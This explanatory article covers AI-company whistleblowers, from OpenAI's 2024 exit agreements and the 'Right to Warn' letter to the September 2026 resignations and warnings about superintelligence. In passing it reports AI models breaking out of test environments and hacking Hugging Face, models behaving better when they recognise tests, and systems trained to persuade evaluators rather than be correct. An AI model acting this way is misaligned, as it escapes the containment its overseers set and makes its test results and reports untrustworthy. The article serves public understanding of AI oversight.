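# AI whistleblowers and their public warnings about superintelligence

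## What is an AI whistleblower, and what are these people warning about?

An AI whistleblower is a current or former employee of an AI company who reports wrongdoing or danger there. Lawyers use the term only for someone who reports through a channel protected by statute. Journalists use it for almost anyone who has worked at such a company and publicly calls its products dangerous. Most people the press has called AI whistleblowers since 2023 fit only the journalists' definition. They have given insider warnings, which are public statements of danger that may or may not include confidential information.

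AI whistleblowers come mainly from four frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI staff in 2021 and makes Claude; Google DeepMind; and xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes Grok. Their central claim is that these companies are trying to build AI systems that people may be unable to control, and that such systems could kill or disempower humanity. This claim perhaps reached its largest audience in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts. More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight, according to an Associated Press story by Huamani (2026), *'Gambling with our lives'*.

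### The terms of the warning

Superintelligence means AI that far outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it. In chess, a good program on a phone now beats the world champion. A superintelligence would have that kind of lead in science, programming, business and persuasion all at once. The mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" in the 1960s, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Researchers disagree about how near it is. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, puts it one to ten years away, while Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that present systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans.

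Many of the insiders worry most about one route to superintelligence, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with less and less human work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point as a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and adds that "we are not there yet". By May 2026, though, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025, while people still chose most of the problems to work on.

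Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers or users intend. One difficulty is that a measure of success can be a poor stand-in for the aim. For example, a call centre that pays staff for short calls soon has staff who hang up on customers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same failure in an experiment where feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at finding correct answers. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from a sound measure. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

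Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. A computer worm is a modest example, since its author cannot recall it once it has copied itself onto thousands of machines. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers refers to humans losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). The insiders' worst case requires both alignment and control to fail, and the two are separate. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) explains that a perfectly aligned system would stay controllable, but developers might also keep a badly aligned one in check with enough safeguards.

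Bengio and colleagues argue that loss of control requires an AI system that can undermine human control, tends to use that capability, and runs somewhere that gives it the opportunity. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at a level that would allow loss of control. They also found that experts disagreed about whether human extinction is plausible. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 experimental studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and called loss of control "weakly plausible". This grade reflects the quality and direction of the evidence, which came largely from artificial test settings, and is not a probability. Insiders who give a probability that AI will kill all or nearly all humans, usually by some date, are estimating the risk of extinction rather than loss of control, and they are relying on their own judgement.

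### Four acts with one name

The press uses "whistleblowing" for at least four different things, which expose the employee to different legal risks and tell the public different things.

- Resigning with a public warning. Coxon left Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He offered his judgement of the two companies, not documents or test results. An employer cannot dismiss someone who has already gone, so the risk lies in contracts that outlast the job and in any shares the person still holds.
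- Speaking publicly while still employed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. A statement like this tells outsiders how the person in charge of the work rates it. The speaker risks the job, and with it the shares not yet earned.
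- Reporting to a manager or a regulator. The engineer Devin Kim alleges in a California lawsuit that xAI fired him in September 2025 after he complained repeatedly about missing safeguards on Grok, as CNA's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* relates. A report of this kind can contain a good deal of confidential detail, but the public may hear of it only if the matter reaches a court. Legislators wrote whistleblower statutes mainly for this act. The risk is retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion or other punishment for the report, and the employee may have to sue to undo it.
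- Passing confidential material to outsiders. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information. Test results, incident logs and model designs can tell outsiders more than any opinion. They also carry the heaviest legal risk, because the employer can sue for breach of contract or misuse of trade secrets as well as dismiss.

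Whether the last example counts as whistleblowing is disputed. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI had itself brought in METR to investigate a break-in by its AI agents, and Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that all three researchers deny having dealt with outsiders beyond their mandate. OpenAI maintains that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", according to its statement in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

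All three had been speaking out for weeks. On September 10, Balesni posted that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy to be allowed to say so. The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reproduces both posts. Whatever its motive, OpenAI's stated reason for firing the three was their handling of information, not their opinions.

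### Opinions and confidential facts

An employee who writes, "I think this technology could kill everyone," is giving an opinion about danger. If the same employee wrote, "Our newest model switched off its monitoring in a test last month, and we released it anyway," they would be revealing a fact that only insiders know. A regulator or journalist could check it, and a government could act on it. Revealing it would also probably breach a non-disclosure agreement, in which an employee promises not to reveal a company's confidential information. An opinion usually does not breach such an agreement, but it may breach a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids criticising the company even with facts that everybody knows.

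Most of the well-known warnings are largely opinion. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* notes that Coxon said in an interview that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared what the pressure to race would do later. A warning two years earlier was also short on specifics. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that the press coverage contained one specific complaint from the group's organiser, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it.

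Platformer also offered the explanation that the signatories' contracts forbade them to say more. This makes vague warnings hard to interpret, because someone with nothing specific to report may publish the same statement as someone whose contract forbids sharing details.

Governments have acted on specific facts before, and such facts give investigators a starting point that an extinction estimate could not. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) recounts that Christopher Wylie risked liability under his non-disclosure agreements in 2018 when he described how the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested data from some 50 million Facebook profiles, and that a series of federal inquiries followed.

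The two are not always easy to tell apart. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic has no plan yet is a judgement, but it concerns internal work that outsiders cannot inspect. A company can also make a secret public whenever it likes. Anthropic described some of the figures on Claude's coding as "previously unreported data from within Anthropic". Anyone can now repeat those figures, but an employee who had posted them a week before Anthropic did might have broken a contract.

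### Why the knowledge of insiders matters

Outsiders can test the models a company releases but not those it keeps for its own use, and they learn of its internal test results and security incidents only if someone discloses them. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* stated that AI companies held "substantial non-public information" about what their systems could do, how well their protective measures worked and how large the various risks were. It added that, as of 2024, companies had only weak obligations to share any of this with governments and none to share it with anyone else. Katyal had described the same problem in older software, where companies used trade secrecy to shield their algorithms from scrutiny, and she proposed protecting whistleblowers as one remedy.

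The companies do not really dispute the point. Anthropic concedes that public benchmarks cannot show how far AI is speeding up AI development, and that evidence on this has to come from inside the developers. Its own evidence included a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the newest model as without any AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Such a figure matters a good deal for judging how close recursive self-improvement is, and nobody outside the company could have measured it. News of the summer 2026 incidents also came from the companies. Huamani reported that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

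The 2024 signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. An engineer who finds that a factory is dumping solvent in a river can name the law it breaks and the agency that enforces it, but an AI researcher who thinks the next model will be impossible to control may have no law or agency to name. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that American protections are generally stronger for public employees than for private ones, although private companies build most of the models.

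Kim's lawsuit shows this effect. His lawyers argue that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. They do not rely on the claim that Grok was dangerous. This wording connects a fear about the future to existing law, and it probably reflects what the law will protect more than how Kim would have put it to his supervisor.

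### How pay in shares works

Frontier developers pay staff partly in company shares, which gives a company a hold over employees that a salary alone would not. The company first promises the employee a number of shares, called a grant. The shares then vest, meaning the employee earns the right to keep them by staying for a set time. Finally, the employee sells them for cash. For example, if a grant of 4,000 shares vests evenly over four years, with nothing earned until the first year is complete, an employee who resigns after 18 months keeps 1,500 shares and forfeits 2,500.

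The promise takes several legal forms. Anthropic grants stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, and restricted stock units, which become shares when they vest. OpenAI long used profit participation units, which are capped claims on future profits, but switched to restricted stock units in January 2026, according to National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026).

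Unvested stock gives a company a hold over its staff, because anyone who quits or is dismissed ordinarily loses it. Coxon told his interviewer that Anthropic staff had to stay six months before their stock vested and that he left after four, so he received none. He presented this as a sign of good faith, since he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value.

Vested equity, the part an employee has already earned, is safer, but shares in a private company can be hard to sell. They have no public market, so staff often wait for the company to arrange a sale. The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion* reported that in early 2026 Anthropic lined up outside investors to buy US$5 billion to US$6 billion of shares from current and former employees with at least 12 months' service. A company that sets the terms of such a sale can, in principle,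 exclude a former employee who criticizes it, who may then own valuable shares but be unable to sell them.

A stock-market listing weakens that control, because shareholders can sell to anyone once any initial waiting period ends. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in autumn 2026. Its roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion of equity between them, an average of about $44 million each, though many will hold far less (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). OpenAI's staff were in a weaker position in 2024, when the company was still private and those who wanted to leave had to consider what they would sign to keep shares they had already earned.

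## How did OpenAI's exit agreements lead to the 2024 demand for a "right to warn"?

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 and was the best known of the early leavers who went on to warn about the technology. Later that month he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed it too, Newser reported. In 2024, his own staff made headlines with the same fear. The dispute at OpenAI was about whether the company was acting on that fear, and whether people who thought it was not could say so after they left.

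Several safety staff left OpenAI in the first half of 2024. William Saunders, a research engineer who later testified to the US Senate, left in February, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, left in April. In May, Jan Leike and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, resigned. They had led the superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power over four years. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI disbanded the team within days, according to NBC Los Angeles. Kokotajlo estimated that by August nearly half of the staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left, according to Goldman's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

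Leike was unusual in giving reasons for leaving. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who wrote in Vox that people were speculating because no former employee was talking. Her report of May 17, 2024 attributed the silence to agreements that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign.

### What leavers had to sign

OpenAI gave departing employees a General Release and Separation Agreement. Anyone who signed it gave up legal claims against the company and accepted several further duties. Employers often ask for promises like these in exchange for severance pay, which employees have not yet earned and can decline. OpenAI instead offered to let employees keep their vested equity, which they already had.

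*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the main clauses. The employee agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party in a way calculated to harm its reputation. Because the clause listed disparaging statements separately from defamatory ones, it could cover true criticism. Piper, as quoted by Willison, reported that the clause lasted for life. A secrecy clause required the employee to keep the terms confidential "now and forever", and Piper found that merely acknowledging the agreement would breach it. Anyone who broke these promises became liable for all the damages OpenAI might suffer, with no limit.

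One separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign the agreement or lose their vested profit participation units, but OpenAI pressed for a faster answer. In two of the cases Vox examined, the papers expired after seven days. When an employee asked for another week to review them, the company replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. It told a colleague who asked for two more weeks that not signing could affect their equity.

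When one departing employee refused to sign the first version and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat. It warned him in new papers that he could not take part in future company-arranged share sales unless he signed. He would have kept his units, but because OpenAI was still private, he might never have been able to sell them. The founding documents of the company that held the equity gave OpenAI complete discretion over who could sell and let it reduce to zero the vested holdings of anyone it had dismissed.

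It is doubtful that a court would have enforced all this. A signatory who later worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, commented on the LessWrong post that, according to legal advice received later, the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. But few people with seven days to decide and most of their wealth at stake would want to risk a lawsuit.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress, and he came to put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. In 2023 he told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety". By his account, Altman claimed to agree but little changed. He also watched the deployment safety board, a joint body with Microsoft that was supposed to review new models for major risks before release, and thought such procedures rarely slowed anything down. When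 he resigned, he told his team he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly", according to a New York Times report carried by NZ Herald.

Kokotajlo declined to sign the exit papers. The New York Times valued the vested equity he stood to lose at roughly $1.7 million, and TIME at about $2 million. In a LessWrong thread by simeon_c, a user who wanted to raise money for him, Kokotajlo estimated that the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. If it was worth $1.7 million, losing it would have left them with around $300,000. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI had fired that spring, said he had also refused to sign.

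Refusing to sign the exit agreement left Kokotajlo free to criticise OpenAI, but not to publish what he had seen there. He explained in the same thread that the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still applied.

### OpenAI's reversal

Altman responded to Piper's report a day later. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed" not to have known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox then published further documents, which showed that Altman had signed the holding company's April 2023 founding papers. Those papers contained the powers to cancel equity and to block its sale, though Altman may not have read every clause.

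On May 23 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. That promise covered Kokotajlo. The company also said it would drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former staff from existing ones, unless OpenAI had also agreed not to disparage them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described this as releasing the majority of former staff. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) credits media coverage with forcing the company to back down, since the law had offered Kokotajlo very little.

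OpenAI released former employees inconsistently and only in part. Some received an email saying that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", a statement of present intention that left the contract in place. Others were released, but only from the non-disparagement clause and a non-solicitation clause, which restricts luring away a company's staff or customers. One of them, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, noticed that the secrecy clause still applied, so announcing the release would have breached it. This person had to write to OpenAI's human resources department for permission to mention the release. On selling shares, a spokesperson said only that former employees had always been eligible to sell at the same price and that OpenAI did not expect this to change.

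*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, of whom five had publicly reported their release. The post named former staff who had since moved into AI policy or safety testing, including Paul Christiano, then head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and questioned how far the public could trust an official who might be unable to criticise a company his job covered. It asked everyone who was free of the agreement to say so, because each statement would make the others' silence easier to interpret. A commenter replied that people in these jobs already avoid criticising individual companies to appear impartial, so the contracts probably constrained them less than the post implied. Nobody had shown that any of the named officials had held anything back, but the secrecy of the agreements made it impossible to rule out.

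In the experience of the signatory who had gone on to METR, ordinary confidentiality agreements did more to prevent criticism than non-disparagement clauses, because they covered anything an employee had observed inside the company. A non-disparagement clause mattered only for criticism based on public facts. Researchers also feared informal punishment, such as a company becoming less willing to collaborate with them or making life harder for their friends who still worked there. If that is right, OpenAI's reversal in May removed the most unusual restriction but left the confidentiality agreements, the most important one, in place.

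### The open letter

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* appeared on June 4, 2024, twelve days after the reversal, and asked for much more than OpenAI had conceded. Of its 13 signatories, 11 were current or former OpenAI employees. Five former employees gave their names: Kokotajlo, Saunders, Jacob Hilton, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Four current employees and two other former employees signed anonymously. The remaining two signatories were Ramana Kumar, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Hinton and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

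The letter's signatories argued that AI companies do not publish everything they know about the risks. As long as no government effectively oversees the companies, the signatories reasoned, employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". But confidentiality agreements allowed employees to raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. The signatories asked every advanced AI company to make four commitments.

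1. Permit criticism. The company would not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over risks, and would not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. Provide an anonymous channel. The company would help set up a "verifiably anonymous" process through which current and former employees could take concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
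3. Support open criticism. Employees could raise such concerns with the public as well as with those three bodies, "so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property interests are appropriately protected".
4. Tolerate disclosure as a last resort. The company would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The commitment to open criticism is fairly modest because it still protects trade secrets. An employee could write that the company's safety testing was inadequate, but could not publish the model's design to prove it. The commitment on last-resort disclosure goes further, but the signatories attached conditions to it. They accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily and that, once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should try it first. Until then, they said, employees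 should remain free to go directly to the public. The letter did not specify who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed, so in practice the employee would often have had to decide.

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected to this part. He agreed that the field needed some whistleblower protection, but thought the letter would let safety staff publish secrets on their own judgement, and that a leak from a frontier developer could itself be dangerous. AI companies had for years let employees discuss the end of humanity in public, on the understanding that they kept confidential information to themselves. Achiam predicted that if safety researchers reserved the right to break that understanding, product teams would stop inviting them to meetings, and the researchers would learn less about the risks they were supposed to catch. This is a serious objection, and an independent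 body that could receive secrets without publishing them would answer much of it. The letter asked for one, but no such body was in place in 2024.

Nanda's position differed from that of the former OpenAI staff. He said he had nothing he wanted to warn about at his current or former employers, and that he had signed because any company trying to build such powerful AI should have to earn the public's trust. Lawrence Lessig, a lawyer who had advised the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, represented the group without pay. He called employees "an important line of safety defence" that would disappear if they could not speak without retribution.

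OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held replied that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and would keep engaging with governments and civil society. She added that employees already had ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous integrity hotline. The hotline was internal, and in her statement Held did not address the letter's requests for a route to an independent organisation or for tolerance of public disclosure.

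### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

That summer, one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint against OpenAI with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), then sent a letter to the agency's chair on July 1. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reported that the letter urged the SEC to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from bringing concerns to regulators. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a law firm's press release, called the contracts illegal because they blocked employees from reporting to federal authorities.

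The complaint was narrower than the open letter and legally stronger. It concerned reports to the government, which an SEC rule already protected from interference, whereas the June signatories wanted a freedom to warn the public that no law gave them. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* quotes OpenAI's response that its whistleblower policy "protects employees' rights to make protected disclosures".

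Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, took up the complaint and wrote to Altman on August 1 (Grassley, 2024). He asked whether OpenAI had rewritten its agreements and requested copies. He also asked how many employees had sought to disclose information to federal authorities since 2023, whether the company had let them, and how many SEC investigations it had faced. His letter cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of its GPT-4o model to meet a May launch date, and that this had prompted several employees to speak out. Unlike most of the warnings that year, the report described a specific event that investigators could check.

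AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, says nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC took direct action on the complaint. The agency could have investigated and closed the matter, or never opened it. The complaint's clearest effect was in Congress, where Grassley introduced a whistleblower bill for AI employees in May 2025.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

In mid-2024 a LessWrong user, habryka, alleged that Anthropic had also used secret non-disparagement agreements. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the company had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that the practice "conflicts with our mission" and that Anthropic had been removing the terms since June 1. He added that anyone who had signed could now say so, and that the company would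 not enforce the clause against someone raising safety concerns. Jack Clark, another co-founder, confirmed that this was the company's official position, according to *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*.

McCandlish also called some of the earlier agreements "unclear" on whether signatories could mention them. Habryka called this false, and Nanda, who had left Anthropic in 2022 after six months, confirmed that his own agreement had plainly forbidden him to reveal that it existed. McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered such a confidential agreement. So when Nanda signed the open letter in June, he was still under a secret promise not to disparage one of the companies it addressed. Anthropic released him from it entirely when he asked. He then wrote that he had nothing very disparaging to say, except that he worried the company was helping speed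 up the race to build more capable models.

Nanda's agreement with Anthropic differed from OpenAI's agreements. He received a cash payment for signing and had no vested equity to lose. McCandlish said Anthropic had never tied these clauses to anyone's vested equity. The promise was also mutual, and it expressly allowed disclosures protected by British employment law and reports to regulators and the police. Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer to explain the terms to him and negotiate changes. Nanda could have refused to sign and lost only the severance money, though he later said he had not seriously considered it. Both companies' secrecy misled outsiders in the same way.

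### What companies had adopted by 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have largely accepted the commitment to permit criticism. Both removed non-disparagement terms from their standard agreements and gave up most of their rights under existing ones. The main exception is mutual agreements, which both companies said they would continue to honour.

Both companies now have anonymous channels, though not quite in the form the letter proposed. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), in force since January, lets people report anonymously, forbids retaliation for concerns raised in good faith and explicitly covers the safety and societal impact of the company's technology. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged it the most comprehensive policy of any frontier developer, after OpenAI closed some of the gaps that AIWI and a group of experts had found in the 2024 version. OpenAI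 (2024) had already stated that the company does not prohibit anyone from reporting to government agencies.

Anthropic has had an anonymous line for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling more dangerous models, since at least 2024. An employee said in a forum post at the time that reports went through an outside platform to McCandlish, the officer responsible for the policy, or to Daniela Amodei on the board. Another user pointed out that she is the sister of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and that staff with a complaint about him might want to send it to someone else. Neither arrangement includes the independent expert organisation the letter called for, which would have avoided this problem.

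Some of this was required by law. Drew, in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, notes that the European Union's AI Act and a California law, SB 53, already mandated protections for employees who report wrongdoing at AI companies. He expected OpenAI's update, which followed similar steps by Anthropic, to pressure the rest of the industry.

Open criticism is harder to judge, because it depends on what happens to people who try it. In 2024, the four serving OpenAI employees who signed a milder letter had not felt able to put their names to it. In September 2026, serving employees of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly gave their own estimates of the chance that AI would kill everyone. OpenAI dismissed one of them, Balesni, the following month, for reasons it says were unrelated to his opinions.

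No frontier developer is known to have made the last commitment, which is to tolerate employees publishing confidential information when other processes have failed. OpenAI's policies make a much narrower promise, to protect disclosures to government agencies. An employee who tries the hotline and the board, then gives a journalist an unpublished test result, still has no assurance from any of these companies that they will keep their job or avoid a lawsuit.

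## What did the resignations of September 2026 say, and what did they change?

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, his warning about superintelligence reached far more people than the warnings of those who had left earlier. Colleagues still at Anthropic publicly agreed with him, and New York City's legislators invited him to testify. It is much less clear whether he changed what AI companies or the federal government did, because staff and executives at those companies had been asking for ways to slow AI development since the summer.

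### The July letter

OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its models had escaped from a test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. The following week, on July 28, employees of nearly a dozen AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then improve too fast for people to understand or control the systems. They argued that society may need to buy time, but that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and the tools for slowing everyone at once do not exist. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

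News reports put the number of signatories from 1,000 to more than 1,300 because the site kept collecting names after the launch, though the text stayed the same. *Pacing the Frontier*, by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), recorded 1,134 on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. *Open letters about AI development*, by Willison (2026), put the count at 1,324 by August 2, which fits the "more than 1,300" that reporters gave in September.

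The four serving OpenAI employees who signed *A Right to Warn* in 2024 all withheld their names. This time the named signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter. Few employees could have feared punishment for signing a letter that their own bosses had signed, though almost a quarter still signed anonymously.

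The letter was also easy to sign. It accused no company of anything and revealed nothing confidential. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, pointed out that the signatories wanted mechanisms ready for later, not a slowdown now, and that they did not spell out the threat to human survival. People who disagreed about how bad the danger was could therefore all sign it. The letter is good evidence that many employees expected automated research to speed up AI, but weaker evidence of how many expected a catastrophe.

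Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went a little further in a podcast interview on the day the letter appeared, saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt. Two days later, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described momentum for a pause or pacing mechanism as at a historic tipping point. At the time, Coxon still worked at Anthropic and was almost unknown.

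### What Coxon said

Coxon is a 27-year-old British researcher who worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that he announced his departure on X on Tuesday, September 8. Other reports date it a day earlier or later.

In an interview for Axios' *Scoop*, he said he had been at Anthropic for four months. Many reports mention three years, but that figure covers his research at OpenAI and Anthropic together. He had therefore spent more than two and a half years at OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, and probably knew it better than the company he was leaving.

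He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff, he wrote, understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no competitor would act as responsibly as they would (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). He thought it arrogant for people inside a private company to take such a gamble for everyone else. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a Turkish translation of the whole thread, includes this passage.

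Coxon told *The Wall Street Journal* that he had joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and had found its efforts sincere. But he had concluded that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans across a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down. He also said that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* summarises the interview in Greek.

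His complaint was about incentives. He had seen no compromise on safety at Anthropic so far, but he told Axios that a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners" or skip steps in its oversight. He said an "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pressing ahead. He also said that models now recognise when someone is testing them, and that this had become "just a daily fact" of the work. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

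Coxon's thread was more hopeful than most headlines about it. He thought warning shots such as the Hugging Face attack had made it more feasible for American companies to agree on a pace. He was less confident about avoiding a global race, which he said might require costly measures such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

Nolan asked other researchers whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or "take this moment to call for different conditions". He described this appeal as a call to follow his lead, but it was broader than that, because a researcher could call for different conditions without resigning.

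Coxon forfeited his Anthropic equity by leaving before it vested, but he still holds equity in OpenAI. A warning that lowered the value of AI companies in general would cost him money, while one that hurt only Anthropic might benefit him slightly. He criticised both companies and described OpenAI's staff as less serious about the danger than Anthropic's, so it is hard to find a financial motive in what he wrote.

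### The insiders who joined him

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, began the reply that contained his extinction estimate with "Jacob is correct here". He also wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger was confirming that people at Anthropic believe AI could kill everyone, without endorsing Coxon's judgement that the company acts irresponsibly.

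Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at Anthropic, supported more of Coxon's account. Coxon had claimed that executives and senior researchers expressed fears in private that they toned down for the press. Marks, who said he was speaking for himself, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said the companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. He also wrote that researchers had no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that "can nudge AIs towards better ...".

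These replies were probably stronger evidence than the resignation. Hubinger and Marks were running teams that worked on the problem, whereas an unhappy employee who leaves may not represent those who stay. They also had unusually good reasons to be careful, since anything they wrote would reflect on their employer. Stanciuc noted that Anthropic had issued no corporate response a day after the resignation.

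On September 11, Joe Benton, a former manager of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, explained on X why he too had left. Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Benton wrote that AI companies were underinvesting in safety and that one of them could lose control of its systems "without the public ever knowing", according to *Second Anthropic insider raises alarm over AI race to superintelligence* (The New Indian Express, 2026). He wanted to work from outside to keep the public informed.

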